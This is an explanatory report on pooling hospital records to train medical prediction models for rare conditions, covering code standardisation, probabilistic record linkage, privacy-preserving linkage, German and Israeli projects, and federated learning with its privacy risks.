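# Linking Hospital Records to Train Medical AI: Benefits for Rare Conditions, Privacy and Governance

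## Why might one hospital's records not be enough?

Clinical prediction models are computer programs that use patterns in earlier patients' records to estimate something about a patient, such as the chance that a disease is present or that a complication will follow. Hospitals hold many such records from ordinary care, but each hospital keeps its own, and an uncommon condition may appear in one hospital's records only a handful of times. Linking records lets a model learn from the patients of many hospitals, either by copying the records into one place or by training at each hospital and combining the results. Health systems in Europe, the United States and England have tried versions of both, and some of these projects have faced serious disputes over privacy and consent.

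### What a hospital records, and in what form

A hospital information system is the software in which a hospital records its patients' care, including the electronic health record. According to *Dosimetry Data Infrastructure for Individualized Radiopharmaceutical Therapy*, a proposal for a Chinese national database, a hospital's laboratory results, images and treatment records typically sit in separate systems, each with its own software.

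MIMIC-IV, a research dataset drawn from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is a good example of what one hospital's records contain. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes data on 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients between 2008 and 2019. Each stay has diagnosis codes, laboratory results, bacterial cultures, prescriptions, a log of the drugs nurses actually gave, and free-text notes such as discharge summaries and radiologists' reports. For billing, trained staff read the signed notes after the stay and assign up to 39 codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard catalogue of diagnoses. The hospital switched from the ninth version to the tenth partway through the period, so even one hospital's records use two versions of the codes.

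The differences between hospitals are much larger. Suppliers built many hospital record systems around their own proprietary formats, often before any common standard for exchanging records existed. *FHIR Data Mapping Quality Assessment* (Seth, Apelgren and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of two systems that hold the same type of information but use different file formats and take their codes from different medical vocabularies. Neither system can interpret the other's entry until someone writes a translation rule. Real systems contain thousands of such data elements.

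Differences between hospitals in practice are harder to measure. *Level of Practice and Alignment With the European Electronic Health Record Exchange* (Januário, Marques and colleagues, 2026) surveyed European health organisations on which fields of a planned EU record format their systems already held in structured form, meaning as separate coded entries that a computer can sort and count. The share was 46 per cent for patient summaries, 35 per cent for laboratory reports and 28 per cent for hospital discharge reports. The 30 responses came from volunteers, who were probably more interested in the subject than the average hospital, so the true shares may well be lower. The same team compared the codes in use for diabetes tests in Hungary and Portugal. Although diabetes is one of the most common chronic diseases, only 14 codes appeared on both Hungary's list of 57 and Portugal's list of 26.

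A national system does not solve the problem by itself. Lithuania runs a central digital health platform, but *Lithuania’s National Digital Health System Architecture, Evolution, and Lessons* reports that other national registers may still use a different code for the same concept, which produces inconsistent counts.

In the United States, 76 per cent of hospitals could electronically send, receive, find and integrate patient records in 2025, up from 23 per cent in 2014, according to official figures in *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026). Clinicians use this exchange to read about the patient they are treating, so a readable document is enough. But training a model requires the same items, in the same form, for thousands of patients.

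### How a model learns from past patients

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* uses a typical set-up, built on MIMIC-IV, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Each admission is one row of a table. The inputs are the patient's age, gender and ethnic group and the codes for that admission's diagnoses and procedures. The last column records whether the patient survived.

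In the simplest kind of model, training gives each input a numerical weight. The program starts with arbitrary weights, adds up the weighted inputs for each past patient, turns the sum into a probability of death, and compares that probability with what happened. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total error, and repeats this many times. If patients with a certain code died more often than otherwise similar patients without it, the weight on that code rises. The program then uses the finished weights to estimate a new patient's probability of death. More complex models have millions of weights and can pick up combinations of inputs, but they are trained by the same comparison of predictions with outcomes.

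To train a model to predict an outcome, the data must contain a fair number of cases of it. In MIMIC-IV, 8,974 hospital stays, about 2 per cent, ended in death, which provides plenty of examples. But for a disease that affects 1 person in 50,000, one would expect only three or four cases among 180,733 patients, if people with the disease were no likelier than others to be admitted. That is too few to show which laboratory results usually accompany the disease and which were coincidence. Accuracy also becomes a useless measure, since a program that answered "no" for every person in the population would be right 99.998 per cent of the time.

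General-purpose language models are trained on medical textbooks and published case reports, and can name a disease that no patient at a given hospital has ever had. Estrella and Hampson, in *Why rare diseases are a proving ground for medical innovation*, mention early work at Vanderbilt University Medical Centre that uses such models to shorten the search for a diagnosis. This weakens the case for pooling records to teach a model about a disease, but does much less to weaken the case for pooling them to test one. Testing still requires real patients who have the disease, to find out how often the model recognises it in real records, with their gaps and abbreviations, and how often it raises a false alarm.

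### Rare diseases and other kinds of rarity

Europe and the United States define a rare disease differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000), which offers incentives to companies that develop medicines for such diseases, sets the limit at "not more than five in 10 thousand persons". The European Medicines Agency's overview, *Orphan designation*, gives the limit as fewer than 5 in 10,000 and estimates that 36 million people in the EU, 1 in 12, have a rare disease. A new regulation will replace the one from 2000. It enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. The draft kept the limit of 5 in 10,000, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug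 regulation*.

American law instead defines a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, according to the FDA, the US medicines regulator. Because that number is fixed, the limit becomes stricter as the population grows. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medicines regulation, calculated that the limit equalled 0.085 per cent of Americans in 1983 and 0.064 per cent in 2014, still somewhat looser than the European 0.05 per cent.

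Both definitions include diseases that differ widely in how common they are. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, analysed Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases, and found that 84.5 per cent of the diseases analysed affect fewer than 1 person in a million. Yet 149 diseases accounted for more than three-quarters of all people with a rare disease. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* drew on the same database and found that 404 diseases accounted for 98 per cent of patients. How much pooling can help depends on how rare the disease is. A disease at the European limit has 500 patients in a population of 1 million, and a large hospital might study it alone. A disease that affects 1 person in a million has one patient in that population, so forty hospitals, each serving 1 million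 people, would have only forty patients between them.

A complication can be rare even when the underlying disease or treatment is common. Millions of people take statins to lower their cholesterol, and a very small number suffer a severe breakdown of muscle. A hospital has many statin patients but too few with this muscle damage to learn who is at risk. Registries of rare diseases won't include them, because none of these people has a rare disease.

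Unusual presentations of common diseases are another problem. Some people having a heart attack feel no chest pain and arrive complaining of nausea or tiredness. The records contain many heart attacks, and a model trained on them may score well overall while missing these patients. These patients are also hard to find afterwards, because if the doctor missed the heart attack too, the record has the wrong diagnosis and the model is trained on the case as an example of something else. Records from more hospitals would include more of these patients, but also more wrong labels.

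### Twenty patients or eight hundred

The invented disease that affects 1 person in 50,000 is 25 times rarer than the European limit for a rare disease, but still more common than over four-fifths of the diseases in the Orphanet analysis. A hospital that serves 1 million people would have 20 patients with it, and forty such hospitals would have 800.

Those totals assume that no two hospitals serve the same people and that every patient attends, and neither is exactly true. Patients move between hospitals often enough that Warren, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Improving data sharing between acute hospitals in England*, set out to count such moves across England, and a person who attends two hospitals could be counted twice. The count also misses patients without a diagnosis. Raycheva, Kostadinov and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape analysis of available European data sources amenable for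 machine learning*, put the average delay in diagnosing a rare disease at up to eight years, so some of the 20 would be recorded under another diagnosis or none. But a specialist centre might see many more than 20, because doctors refer patients to it from far outside its own area.

An estimate based on 800 patients is much more precise than one based on 20. Suppose 60 per cent of the patients studied have a raised level of some enzyme in the blood. The 95 per cent margin of error on that figure is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n), where n is the number of patients. With 20 patients the margin is about 21 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. With 800 it is about 3 points. Forty times as many patients make the estimate roughly six times as precise, because precision grows with the square root of the number of patients.

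Small numbers are an even bigger problem for less common signs. If 1 patient in 20 has a particular rash, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the hospital's 20 patients has it, in which case a model trained there could not learn to connect the rash with the disease. Among 800 patients, about 40 would be expected to have the rash.

Small patient numbers also make testing less reliable. Developers normally test a model on patients they have kept out of its training. If they set aside a quarter of 20 patients, each of those 5 changes the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points, so a model that finds four scores 80 per cent and one that finds three scores 60 per cent. If they set aside a quarter of 800, each of those 200 changes the rate by half a point. A single hospital might therefore build a good model without being able to tell that it is good.

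This calculation accounts only for chance. It assumes that the 800 patients are similar in the ways that matter and that the forty hospitals recorded them in the same way, which the Hungarian and Portuguese codes give some reason to doubt.

### Three ways to use many hospitals' records

In a central pool, hospitals copy their records into one place, where developers train the model. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its records, trains the model on its own computers, and sends only model updates to a coordinator, which combines them. In a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment, approved researchers analyse records inside a controlled computer system, and only checked results may leave.

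These arrangements can overlap. For example, a central pool may sit inside a secure data environment. In *A Privacy-Preserving Ecosystem for Developing Machine Learning Algorithms Using Patient Data*, Süwer, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested a mixture at a children's hospital in Munich, where staff ran outside developers' models on the real records and sent back only summary scores. Their reason was that few patients have any one rare disease, and even fewer of them are children.

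Whichever arrangement hospitals choose, training a model on their records is a secondary use, which means using care records for something other than the patient's own care. Research and health planning are also secondary uses. A patient who gave a blood sample to get better may never benefit from the model. MIMIC-IV is a case of secondary use, and the hospital's ethics board approved it without asking each patient for consent. Database holders can be cautious about such uses. Raycheva and colleagues surveyed 330 European health databases, and of the 108 respondents who answered a question about sharing data with a project on rare-disease screening, 18 expressed direct willingness.

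Much of the argument over secondary use of patient records is about how easily someone could trace a record back to a person. De-identified data are records from which names and other direct identifiers have been removed. One standard under the US health privacy law HIPAA requires removing 18 listed kinds of identifier. For the MIMIC-IV dataset, Johnson and colleagues removed these, shifted all of each patient's dates by the same amount to preserve the intervals between events, and blanked out identifying words in the notes.

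In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the identifiers, but someone could still trace the code back to the person, for instance with a table that matches codes to names. A dataset can be both de-identified and pseudonymised if the names have been removed but such a table still exists. Data are anonymous when no one can reasonably be identified from them by any route, and data protection law no longer applies to them.

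The last standard is far harder to meet than the first, and hardest for the patients whom pooling is supposed to help. With the name removed, a record of an ordinary broken wrist could belong to thousands of people, but a record of the example disease from a known hospital could belong to only 20, and age and sex might be enough to single out one of them. The questions to settle are therefore how much a model gains from the other 780 patients, which patients benefit, and what all 800 risk when hospitals use their records this way.

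## How are records from different hospitals joined and made comparable?

Before a model can learn from forty hospitals' records, staff must extract the records from each hospital's systems, convert them to one format and one set of codes, check the result, and work out which records belong to the same person. Federated learning needs most of this work too, because a model cannot learn much from a blood test that every hospital records differently.

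### Extraction and common data models

Israel's network of government hospitals has joined records from six sites and made them comparable. The resulting database, described in *Kineret* (Rappoport, Livne and colleagues, 2025), covers 6.8 million people and 1.36 billion measurements. Inside each hospital, a program copies the records, replaces each patient's national identity number with a code, deletes telephone numbers and addresses, and only then sends the data to a cloud server. The hospitals used the same main record system, but each had customised it, so the team had to adapt the program to individual sites.

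The team then translated the records into the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model, an agreed format and set of codes that every hospital uses for the research copy of its records. The model has separate tables for patients, visits, diagnoses, drugs, procedures and measurements. A creatinine test, which shows how well the kidneys work, becomes one row in the measurement table, with the patient's code, the date, the result, and standard codes for the test and its unit. Once several hospitals have filled in the same tables, a researcher can run one program on all their data.

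Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a standard for exchanging records between systems. It divides a record into small units called resources, such as one diagnosis or one laboratory result. A FHIR profile specifies which fields a resource must contain and which list of codes each field uses.

Other formats cover only one part of medicine. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* presents a minimum set of items that doctors and data scientists from eight American health systems agreed on for intensive care. They converted the records of 94,356 patients from 33 hospitals and then, without moving the records, tested an existing model for predicting death in hospital. A narrow format like this takes less work to fill in, but it can't be used to study what happened to the patients before or after intensive care.

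Common data models are still far from universal. In the 2022 survey by Raycheva and colleagues, only four European databases reported using OMOP, though more than half of the respondents skipped that part of the questionnaire.

### Codes, units and checks

The six Israeli hospitals used more than 64,000 local codes. Some had descriptions in Hebrew, and the health ministry had added its own entries to the ICD. A language model matched about 85 per cent of the terms to standard ones with an accuracy above 0.9. Pharmacists, laboratory staff and physicians matched the rest by hand. The 64,000 codes became about 33,000, partly because several local codes often meant the same thing.

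Translation can also lose information. In *'Crossing borders' in data standardisation*, researchers tried to translate 306 terms from cancer trials in the Netherlands, Norway and Finland into OMOP's vocabulary and found no match for 65 of them. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) reports that the MSFC, a disability score for multiple sclerosis, has no OMOP code of its own. Even a successful match can introduce an error. *Addressing Data Quality Challenges in Lung Cancer Data* describes a hospital whose records used both C34.1 and C34.10 for cancer of the upper lobe of the lung. The two codes mean the same thing but were translated into different OMOP codes. Estonia's national dataset keeps the original codes next to the translations so that researchers can still consult them, as *Data Resource Profile* explains.

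Language models are taking over part of this work. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) presents a system in which a model looks up candidate codes in the current OMOP vocabulary and a person guides the choice. In the ICT&health interview *Siloed, protected. Science rethinks how to use health data* (2026), Fabian Prasser, who heads the data integration centre at the Charité hospital in Berlin, suggested that hospitals might no longer need to put so much effort into coding at the point of care if machines could interpret the data later, provided the machines had enough information. Hospitals would still need to record the details to be interpreted.

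Laboratory results need both a standard code and a standard unit. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* (Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-safety project that used records of about 500,000 patients at ten German university hospitals. All the hospitals had adopted the same FHIR profiles, yet they wrote the same unit in different ways, such as "mg/dL" and "mg / dL", and sometimes the number did not fit the unit. If a program reads a result in grams per litre as milligrams per litre, the value is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

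Automatic checks can catch some of these errors. Kineret's team compared the number of entries before and after translation to make sure that none had been lost or duplicated. The team also rebuilds the whole database every quarter, because staff often correct a patient's record days or months after the visit. In the German project, the software stopped when two entries contradicted each other and issued a warning when a value fell outside the expected range.

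These checks and the project's own requirements removed more than half of the hospital stays. Kesselmeier and colleagues began with 788,127 stays and excluded 75,109 for technical reasons, most often because two stays by the same patient overlapped. They also required each stay to include at least one precisely coded drug, which left 365,344 stays. The share of stays with any drug data ranged from 10 to 100 per cent between hospitals, partly because some wards did not yet document drugs electronically. Converting records to a common format does not remove such differences. Some hospitals' data also did not separate diagnoses known on admission from those made during the stay, so a model meant to predict a complication could be given that complication as an input.

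### Deciding which records belong to the same person

Record linkage means deciding which records in different systems belong to the same person. It matters especially for rare diseases, because patients often attend both a local hospital and a distant specialist centre. Without linkage, each hospital has only part of the patient's history, and the patient appears in the pooled data as two people. If one record goes into the training data and the other into the test data, the test is also unfairly easy, because the model has already trained on that patient.

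Linkage can add facts that no hospital has. Of the roughly 603,000 deaths in the Kineret database, 78 per cent were identified from government records and only 14 per cent from hospital discharge summaries. A model using only the summaries would have classed many dead patients as survivors.

Israel could link records by exact match because every resident has an identity number. The program turns the same number into the same code at every hospital, so records with matching codes belong to the same person. Without such a number, software has to compare details such as date of birth, sex and postcode. Requiring all of these to match exactly misses anyone who has moved house or whose date of birth a clerk mistyped.

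Probabilistic linkage instead gives each field a weight. Let *m* be the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and *u* the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. If the field agrees, its weight is log₂(*m*/*u*). If it differs, the weight is log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The software adds up the weights, and each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

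The table shows invented but plausible values for a region of 1 million people in which each postcode covers about 10,000.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 1 in 30,000 | +14.8 | −5.1 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 1 in 2 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.90 | 1 in 100 | +6.5 | −3.3 |

Date of birth carries the most weight because two strangers rarely share one. Agreement on sex adds only one point because two strangers have the same sex half the time. If all three fields agree, the total is 22.3, which means that this agreement is about 5.2 million times more likely if the records belong to one person than if they belong to two.

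The second hospital has 1 million records to compare, so even a record that agrees on date of birth, sex and postcode may belong to someone else. Suppose exactly one of the records belongs to the patient. The odds for any given record start at 1 to 1 million, and agreement on all three fields raises them to about 5 to 1, a probability of 84 per cent. If only one patient in ten has attended both hospitals, the probability falls to 34 per cent. The three fields are therefore not enough for automatic linkage here, although *Anonymization* recounts that they were enough for the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney to find a state governor's medical records in 1997.

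A matching surname adds 9.9 points if surnames agree for 95 per cent of true pairs and for 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers. Agreement on all four fields then makes a link almost certain, provided that the patient has a record at the second hospital. Under the same assumption, the probability of a correct link for a patient who has moved to another postcode is about 85 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent without the surname.

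Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, but they aren't in families. Twins share a birthday, usually a surname and often a postcode. Most rare diseases are genetic, so twins may well both have the disease, and careless linkage could merge two patients into one. Linkage teams therefore usually set two thresholds. The software accepts pairs above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and people examine the pairs in between.

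Finally, the software puts all of a person's visits under one code and removes repeated entries for the same event, such as a test result that the specialist centre copied from the local hospital's referral letter.

### Linking records without sharing names

Hospitals can link records without giving researchers any names. In one arrangement, each hospital sends names and birth dates, but no medical data, to a trusted third party. The third party matches entries for the same person and returns a study code for each patient, and the hospitals then send the researchers medical data under that code. Neither the third party nor the researchers hold both names and medical data. This separation is weaker in a study of a single disease, because being on the list reveals a patient's diagnosis to the third party.

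If data protection rules forbid sending names even to a third party, hospitals can encode them first. The simplest method is hashing, which turns text into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. In the United States, which has no universal patient number, organisations often make encoded "tokens" in a similar way from details such as name, birth date and place of residence, according to *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies*. But a single typing error produces a completely different hash. Anyone who obtains the secret key used for hashing can also guess identities by encoding every likely name and birth date and looking for matches.

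Bloom filters let software match names despite typing errors. A Bloom filter starts as a row of zeros. The software splits a name into pairs of neighbouring letters, and each pair changes a few positions in the row to ones. "Katharina" has eight such pairs and "Katarina" seven, and they share six, which gives a similarity of 2 × 6 ÷ (8 + 7), or 0.8. Software can estimate that similarity by comparing the two rows, without seeing either name.

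This tolerance is also a weakness, because common names and letter pairs produce common patterns. An attacker with a public list of names can try to match the most frequent patterns to the most frequent names. *Mainzelliste*, a review of ten years of a German linkage program, describes a "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and developers and concludes that Bloom filters do not protect particularly vulnerable groups well enough. DigiNet, a German study that linked cancer-registry records to insurance claims, used a randomised method to choose the positions, as described in *Concept and feasibility of privacy-preserving record linkage of cancer registry data*.

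A stronger option is secure multi-party computation, in which computers at several hospitals jointly work out whether records match without revealing their inputs to one another. The developers of Mainzelliste have tested it in a pilot study but still consider it somewhat experimental.

### How a few wrong codes swamp a rare disease

Training and testing a model both require knowing which patients have the disease, and usually the only practical guide is the diagnosis code. Suppose a hospital has 1 million records, and 20 of them belong to patients with the invented disease. If staff enter its code by mistake on 1 in 10,000 of the other records, that adds about 100 false cases, so only 20 of the 120 labelled patients, about 17 per cent, have the disease.

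The same error rate hardly matters for a common disease. If 1 person in 20 has it, the hospital has 50,000 true cases and 95 false ones, so 99.8 per cent of the patients labelled with the disease have it.

Pooling does not solve the problem, because forty such hospitals would have 800 true cases and about 4,000 false ones. A model trained on those labels would mostly learn what miscoded patients have in common. The labels would also distort testing, because a perfect model that identified only the 800 true patients would be scored as having missed the other 4,000.

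In *Decentralized rare disease studies in Germany*, Zoch, Gierschner and colleagues (2026) found that patient counts were too high at some hospitals for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and other organs. Staff had sometimes recorded the diagnosis when they ordered a sweat test for the disease, even if the result did not confirm it. The team therefore counted only patients with at least two cystic fibrosis diagnoses in their history.

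Such a rule can help a lot, but it can also exclude real patients. Suppose that in the invented example 10 of the 100 mistaken codes recur at a later visit and 18 of the 20 true patients have a second code. The rule then raises the share of real cases from 17 to 64 per cent but loses two true patients. Because the numbers are small, a specialist could read all 120 records.

### Why ICD codes miss most rare diseases

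The ICD puts many rare diseases under broad headings. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026), in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*, compared it with the 6,527 rare disorders in the Orphanet database. ICD-10 had an exact equivalent for 415 (6.4 per cent) and ICD-11 for 14.7 per cent, although the comparison with ICD-11 was still incomplete.

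More common rare diseases are more likely to have their own code. According to *Pareto-principle in rare disease education*, 49 per cent of the most prevalent rare diseases had a specific ICD-10 code, against 26 per cent of the next most prevalent group. *The interoperability between the Spanish version of the International Classification of Diseases* matched 5,664 rare diseases to only 1,700 codes, some of which covered 50 or more diseases. If the invented disease shared a code with nine others that were equally common, its 20 patients would be among 200 with the same code.

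Orphanet gives every rare disease its own number, called an ORPHAcode, and never reuses a number for another disease. Atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome, which destroys red blood cells and damages the kidneys, is ORPHA:2134. One code marks patients who still have no diagnosis after a full investigation, which could help researchers find the people a diagnostic model is meant for. *ORPHAcodes use for the coding of rare diseases* reports a trial in five European countries and regions, which found ORPHAcodes more precise than the corresponding ICD-10 codes in 83.4 per cent of cases.

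Converting records to a common data model such as OMOP cannot add detail that the original codes lack. OMOP's standard vocabulary for diagnoses, SNOMED CT, is much larger than ICD and has an exact equivalent for 94.8 per cent of Orphanet's disorders. But if a hospital recorded an ICD code that covers 50 diseases, the OMOP copy will be just as vague. The doctor's letter may name the disease, and language models could read far more of these letters than people could.

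Since April 2023, German hospitals have had to add more specific codes, including ORPHAcodes, when they bill for inpatients with rare diseases. This requirement does not cover outpatients, who make up most people with rare diseases. Zoch and colleagues also worry that linking the codes to billing may encourage hospitals to record too many rare diseases.

### Europe's networks of specialist centres

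The European Reference Networks connect specialist centres for rare and complex diseases across the EU and Norway. A joint project called JARDIN is trying to integrate them into national health systems. According to *The JARDIN Hackathon to Seek Solutions to Overcome Technical Barriers* (2025), the project's survey found that a few countries have fully digital systems with national registries and standard codes, while most still rely at least partly on paper. Sharing a patient's data with a network is therefore mostly manual.

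In April 2025, 47 specialists from ten countries spent four hours designing a better system. Their test case was a doctor looking for clinical trial patients in several hospitals. In their design, the doctor's query goes to each hospital, where software checks whether the hospital's rules and the patients' consent allow it and returns only combined results. The task included converting ICD-10 codes and free text into Orphanet codes. The participants worked with sample data generated by an AI system, so the design has not yet been tested on real hospital records.

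French hospitals enter core facts about each patient with a rare eye disease in BaMaRa, the national rare-disease system. *Launching a multi-level data strategy for rare eye diseases* (Beluffi-Marin, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes a working tool that copies those facts into a specialised database, so nobody has to retype them. Researchers then add genetic results and eye images. A similar tool to send the data to the European registry is still in development.

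### Germany's attempt to count rare-disease patients

Germany's 36 university hospitals treat about two million inpatients a year, and each runs its own hospital information system. Under the federally supported Medical Informatics Initiative, every university hospital set up a data integration centre to collect its records and prepare them for research. The centres agreed on a Core Data Set, a collection of FHIR profiles. Its basic modules cover data such as diagnoses and laboratory results, and its extension modules cover specialties such as cancer. According to *Leveraging Interoperable Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data for Distributed Analyses*, work on the definitions began in 2017, and the centres introduced the modules gradually because the source systems varied so much.

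The CORD-MI project used this network to study four rare diseases: cystic fibrosis, the metabolic disorder phenylketonuria, Kawasaki disease (an inflammation of the blood vessels in young children), and MIS-C (an inflammatory illness that can follow COVID-19 in children). *Secondary use of patient data within decentralized studies* (Zoch, Gierschner and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Doctors wrote the research questions, and data scientists turned them into analysis programs. Each hospital ran the programs on its own records and sent back only counts, which a central office added up. To protect patients, the programs reported any count from 1 to 4 as "<5".

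The studies took 13 months, from November 2022 to December 2023. Researchers had to apply through a national portal, and a committee at each hospital decided whether to take part. According to the 2024 paper, every hospital also needed its own ethics vote because state laws and hospital rules differ, but according to the 2026 paper, some hospitals followed the Würzburg committee's vote. Some hospitals ran their analyses on systems classed as critical infrastructure and had to put the project's open-source software through a long security approval.

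Even in the shared format, the records were not uniform because hospitals interpreted the FHIR profiles differently, so the programs went through many rounds of testing and correction. Only 9 of 14 hospitals could help show whether Kawasaki disease and MIS-C varied by region. The others could not, or were not allowed to, include patients' postcodes, although the Core Data Set has a field for them.

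Seventeen hospitals supplied data on cystic fibrosis, recording between 86 and 118 deliveries by women with the disease from 2015 to 2021. The range is wide because each count given as "<5" could be anything from one to four. The planners had expected about 50 such pregnancies a year in the whole country, or roughly 350 over the period, so the hospitals probably saw between a quarter and a third of them. The team could not answer its main question, how many of these women gave birth at a hospital with a specialist cystic fibrosis centre, because it had not recorded which hospitals had one.

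Some findings were clear despite the masking. Gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy, appeared in 25 to 52 cases. Even the lowest estimate is about a fifth of the deliveries, compared with roughly 8 per cent of pregnancies in Europe. Other results were too imprecise to use. Among patients with phenylketonuria, between 2 and 8 had moderate depressive episodes and between 1 and 4 had another type, so the team could not say which was more common.

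MIS-C cases were hard to identify because the condition had no code until 2021. The hospitals recorded between 128 and 140 cases that year. The team tried to find earlier cases through codes for similar conditions, but before the pandemic the hospitals were already using those codes for hundreds of patients a year.

Because the hospitals did not link their records, a patient who attended two of them may appear twice in the totals. Zoch and colleagues propose linkage through a trusted third party for patients who consent. For the masked counts, they suggest a secure sum, a form of secure multi-party computation. A hospital with three patients could split that count into random parts, say 41, −60 and 22, keep one and send the other two to different hospitals. Every hospital does the same, adds up the parts it holds and reports only that sum. The reported sums add up to the true total without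 any hospital revealing its own count. The method would have replaced the range of 86 to 118 deliveries with a single number. It protects only the individual hospitals' counts, however, and for a very rare disease the total itself may be small enough to identify particular patients.

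## Can hospitals train a shared model without moving the records?

The German hospitals exchanged only counts, but to train a shared model, hospitals have to exchange the model itself many times. The records stay where they are. In a 2025 test on rare genetic syndromes, models trained this way were at least 90 per cent as accurate as models trained on pooled records. However, the exchanged models can reveal information about patients.

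### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the usual method at Google. They designed it for phones, whose owners might not want to upload their messages to a company's servers. With hospitals, one round has four steps:

1. A coordinator, such as a server at one university, sends every hospital the same model.
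2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, often going through them several times, and so ends up with slightly different weights.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages them, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of patients, and sends the result out as the starting point for the next round.

For any one weight, the average is

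*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *n*) × *w*ₖ

where *n*ₖ is the number of patients at hospital *k*, *n* is the total number of patients, and *w*ₖ is the value that hospital *k* returned. Suppose a hospital with 900 patients returns 2.0 and a hospital with 100 patients returns 3.0. The average is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1. The coordinator does the same for every weight in the model, of which there may be millions.

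Averaging two models can fail. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged them. The average was much worse than either model when the two had started from different random weights, but better than both when they had started from the same weights. This is why every round begins with a common model.

If each hospital takes a single small training step on all its records before the models are averaged, the weighted average is exactly the model that one step on the pooled records would have produced. Training longer between averages reduces the number of rounds needed, but gives the hospitals' models more time to drift apart.

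The weighting can work against a small specialist centre. Suppose the hospital with 100 patients is such a centre and treats 45 of the 50 patients who have a rare disease. It has 90 per cent of the cases but only 10 per cent of the influence on the average. The weighting alone isn't unfair, because a central pool would also count each patient once. The problem arises when hospitals train their models for a long time before averaging them. The large hospital's model, trained on 5 cases among 900 patients, learns to predict "no" almost every time, and then gets nine times the weight of the centre's model.

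The coordinator could instead weight hospitals by their number of cases, which would change the average in the example from 2.1 to 2.9, or weight them all equally, which would give 2.5. Either choice gives the rare disease more influence, but the model would then tend to overestimate how common the disease is, and its probabilities would need correcting. The centre's practices, such as its referral patterns and laboratory methods, would also influence the model more.

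### What an update can reveal

An update contains no names or records, but it is calculated from records, and an attacker can sometimes work backwards to recover information about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. If the model has a separate weight for each word, that weight changes only when the user has typed the word, so the changed weights reveal which words the user typed. Likewise, if a model has a weight for the ORPHAcode of the invented disease and only one hospital's update changes it, the coordinator knows that this hospital has at least one patient with the disease.

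Other attackers try to rebuild whole records. They start with a guess, calculate the update it would have produced, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this on images, with a coordinator that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. They found that rebuilding images from modern models was improbable, even when an update came from a single image. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated-learning software, but they got this result after trying to strengthen the attack.

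Their result does not cover attackers who already know roughly what the images look like. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes how an attacker can use an image generator trained on public pictures to narrow the search, and large public collections of medical images exist. In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) developed a defence for medical images and tested it on several types of scan.

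Most hospital records are tables, and the evidence on tables is less reassuring. Researchers used to think tables were safer, partly because an attacker who rebuilds a row of numbers can't tell by looking whether it is right. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest coordinator can tamper with the model it sends out, recover exact rows even from updates that combine many people, and confirm that the rows are correct. The attack assumes that hospitals use the model they receive without checking it, and that each hospital takes one training step per round. Hospitals that inspect the model and run a coordinator they trust are much less exposed.

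The possibility of such attacks has already affected a Swedish project. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. IMY, the Swedish privacy regulator, reviewed the legal questions with them in 2022. According to IMY's *English Summary* of the case, either hospital could extract personal data from the other's contribution, though with difficulty, so combining the two models would count as disclosing patient data. IMY added that it might reach a different conclusion about other forms of federated learning. The project did not continue after the review, although Valadi and colleagues report that the Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning.

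### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation applies the secure sum suggested for the German counts to whole models, so the coordinator can calculate the average without seeing any one hospital's update. In the example above, each hospital would multiply its weight by its number of patients, so the first would contribute 1,800 to the sum and the second 300. Dividing the total of 2,100 by the 1,000 patients gives an average weight of 2.1.

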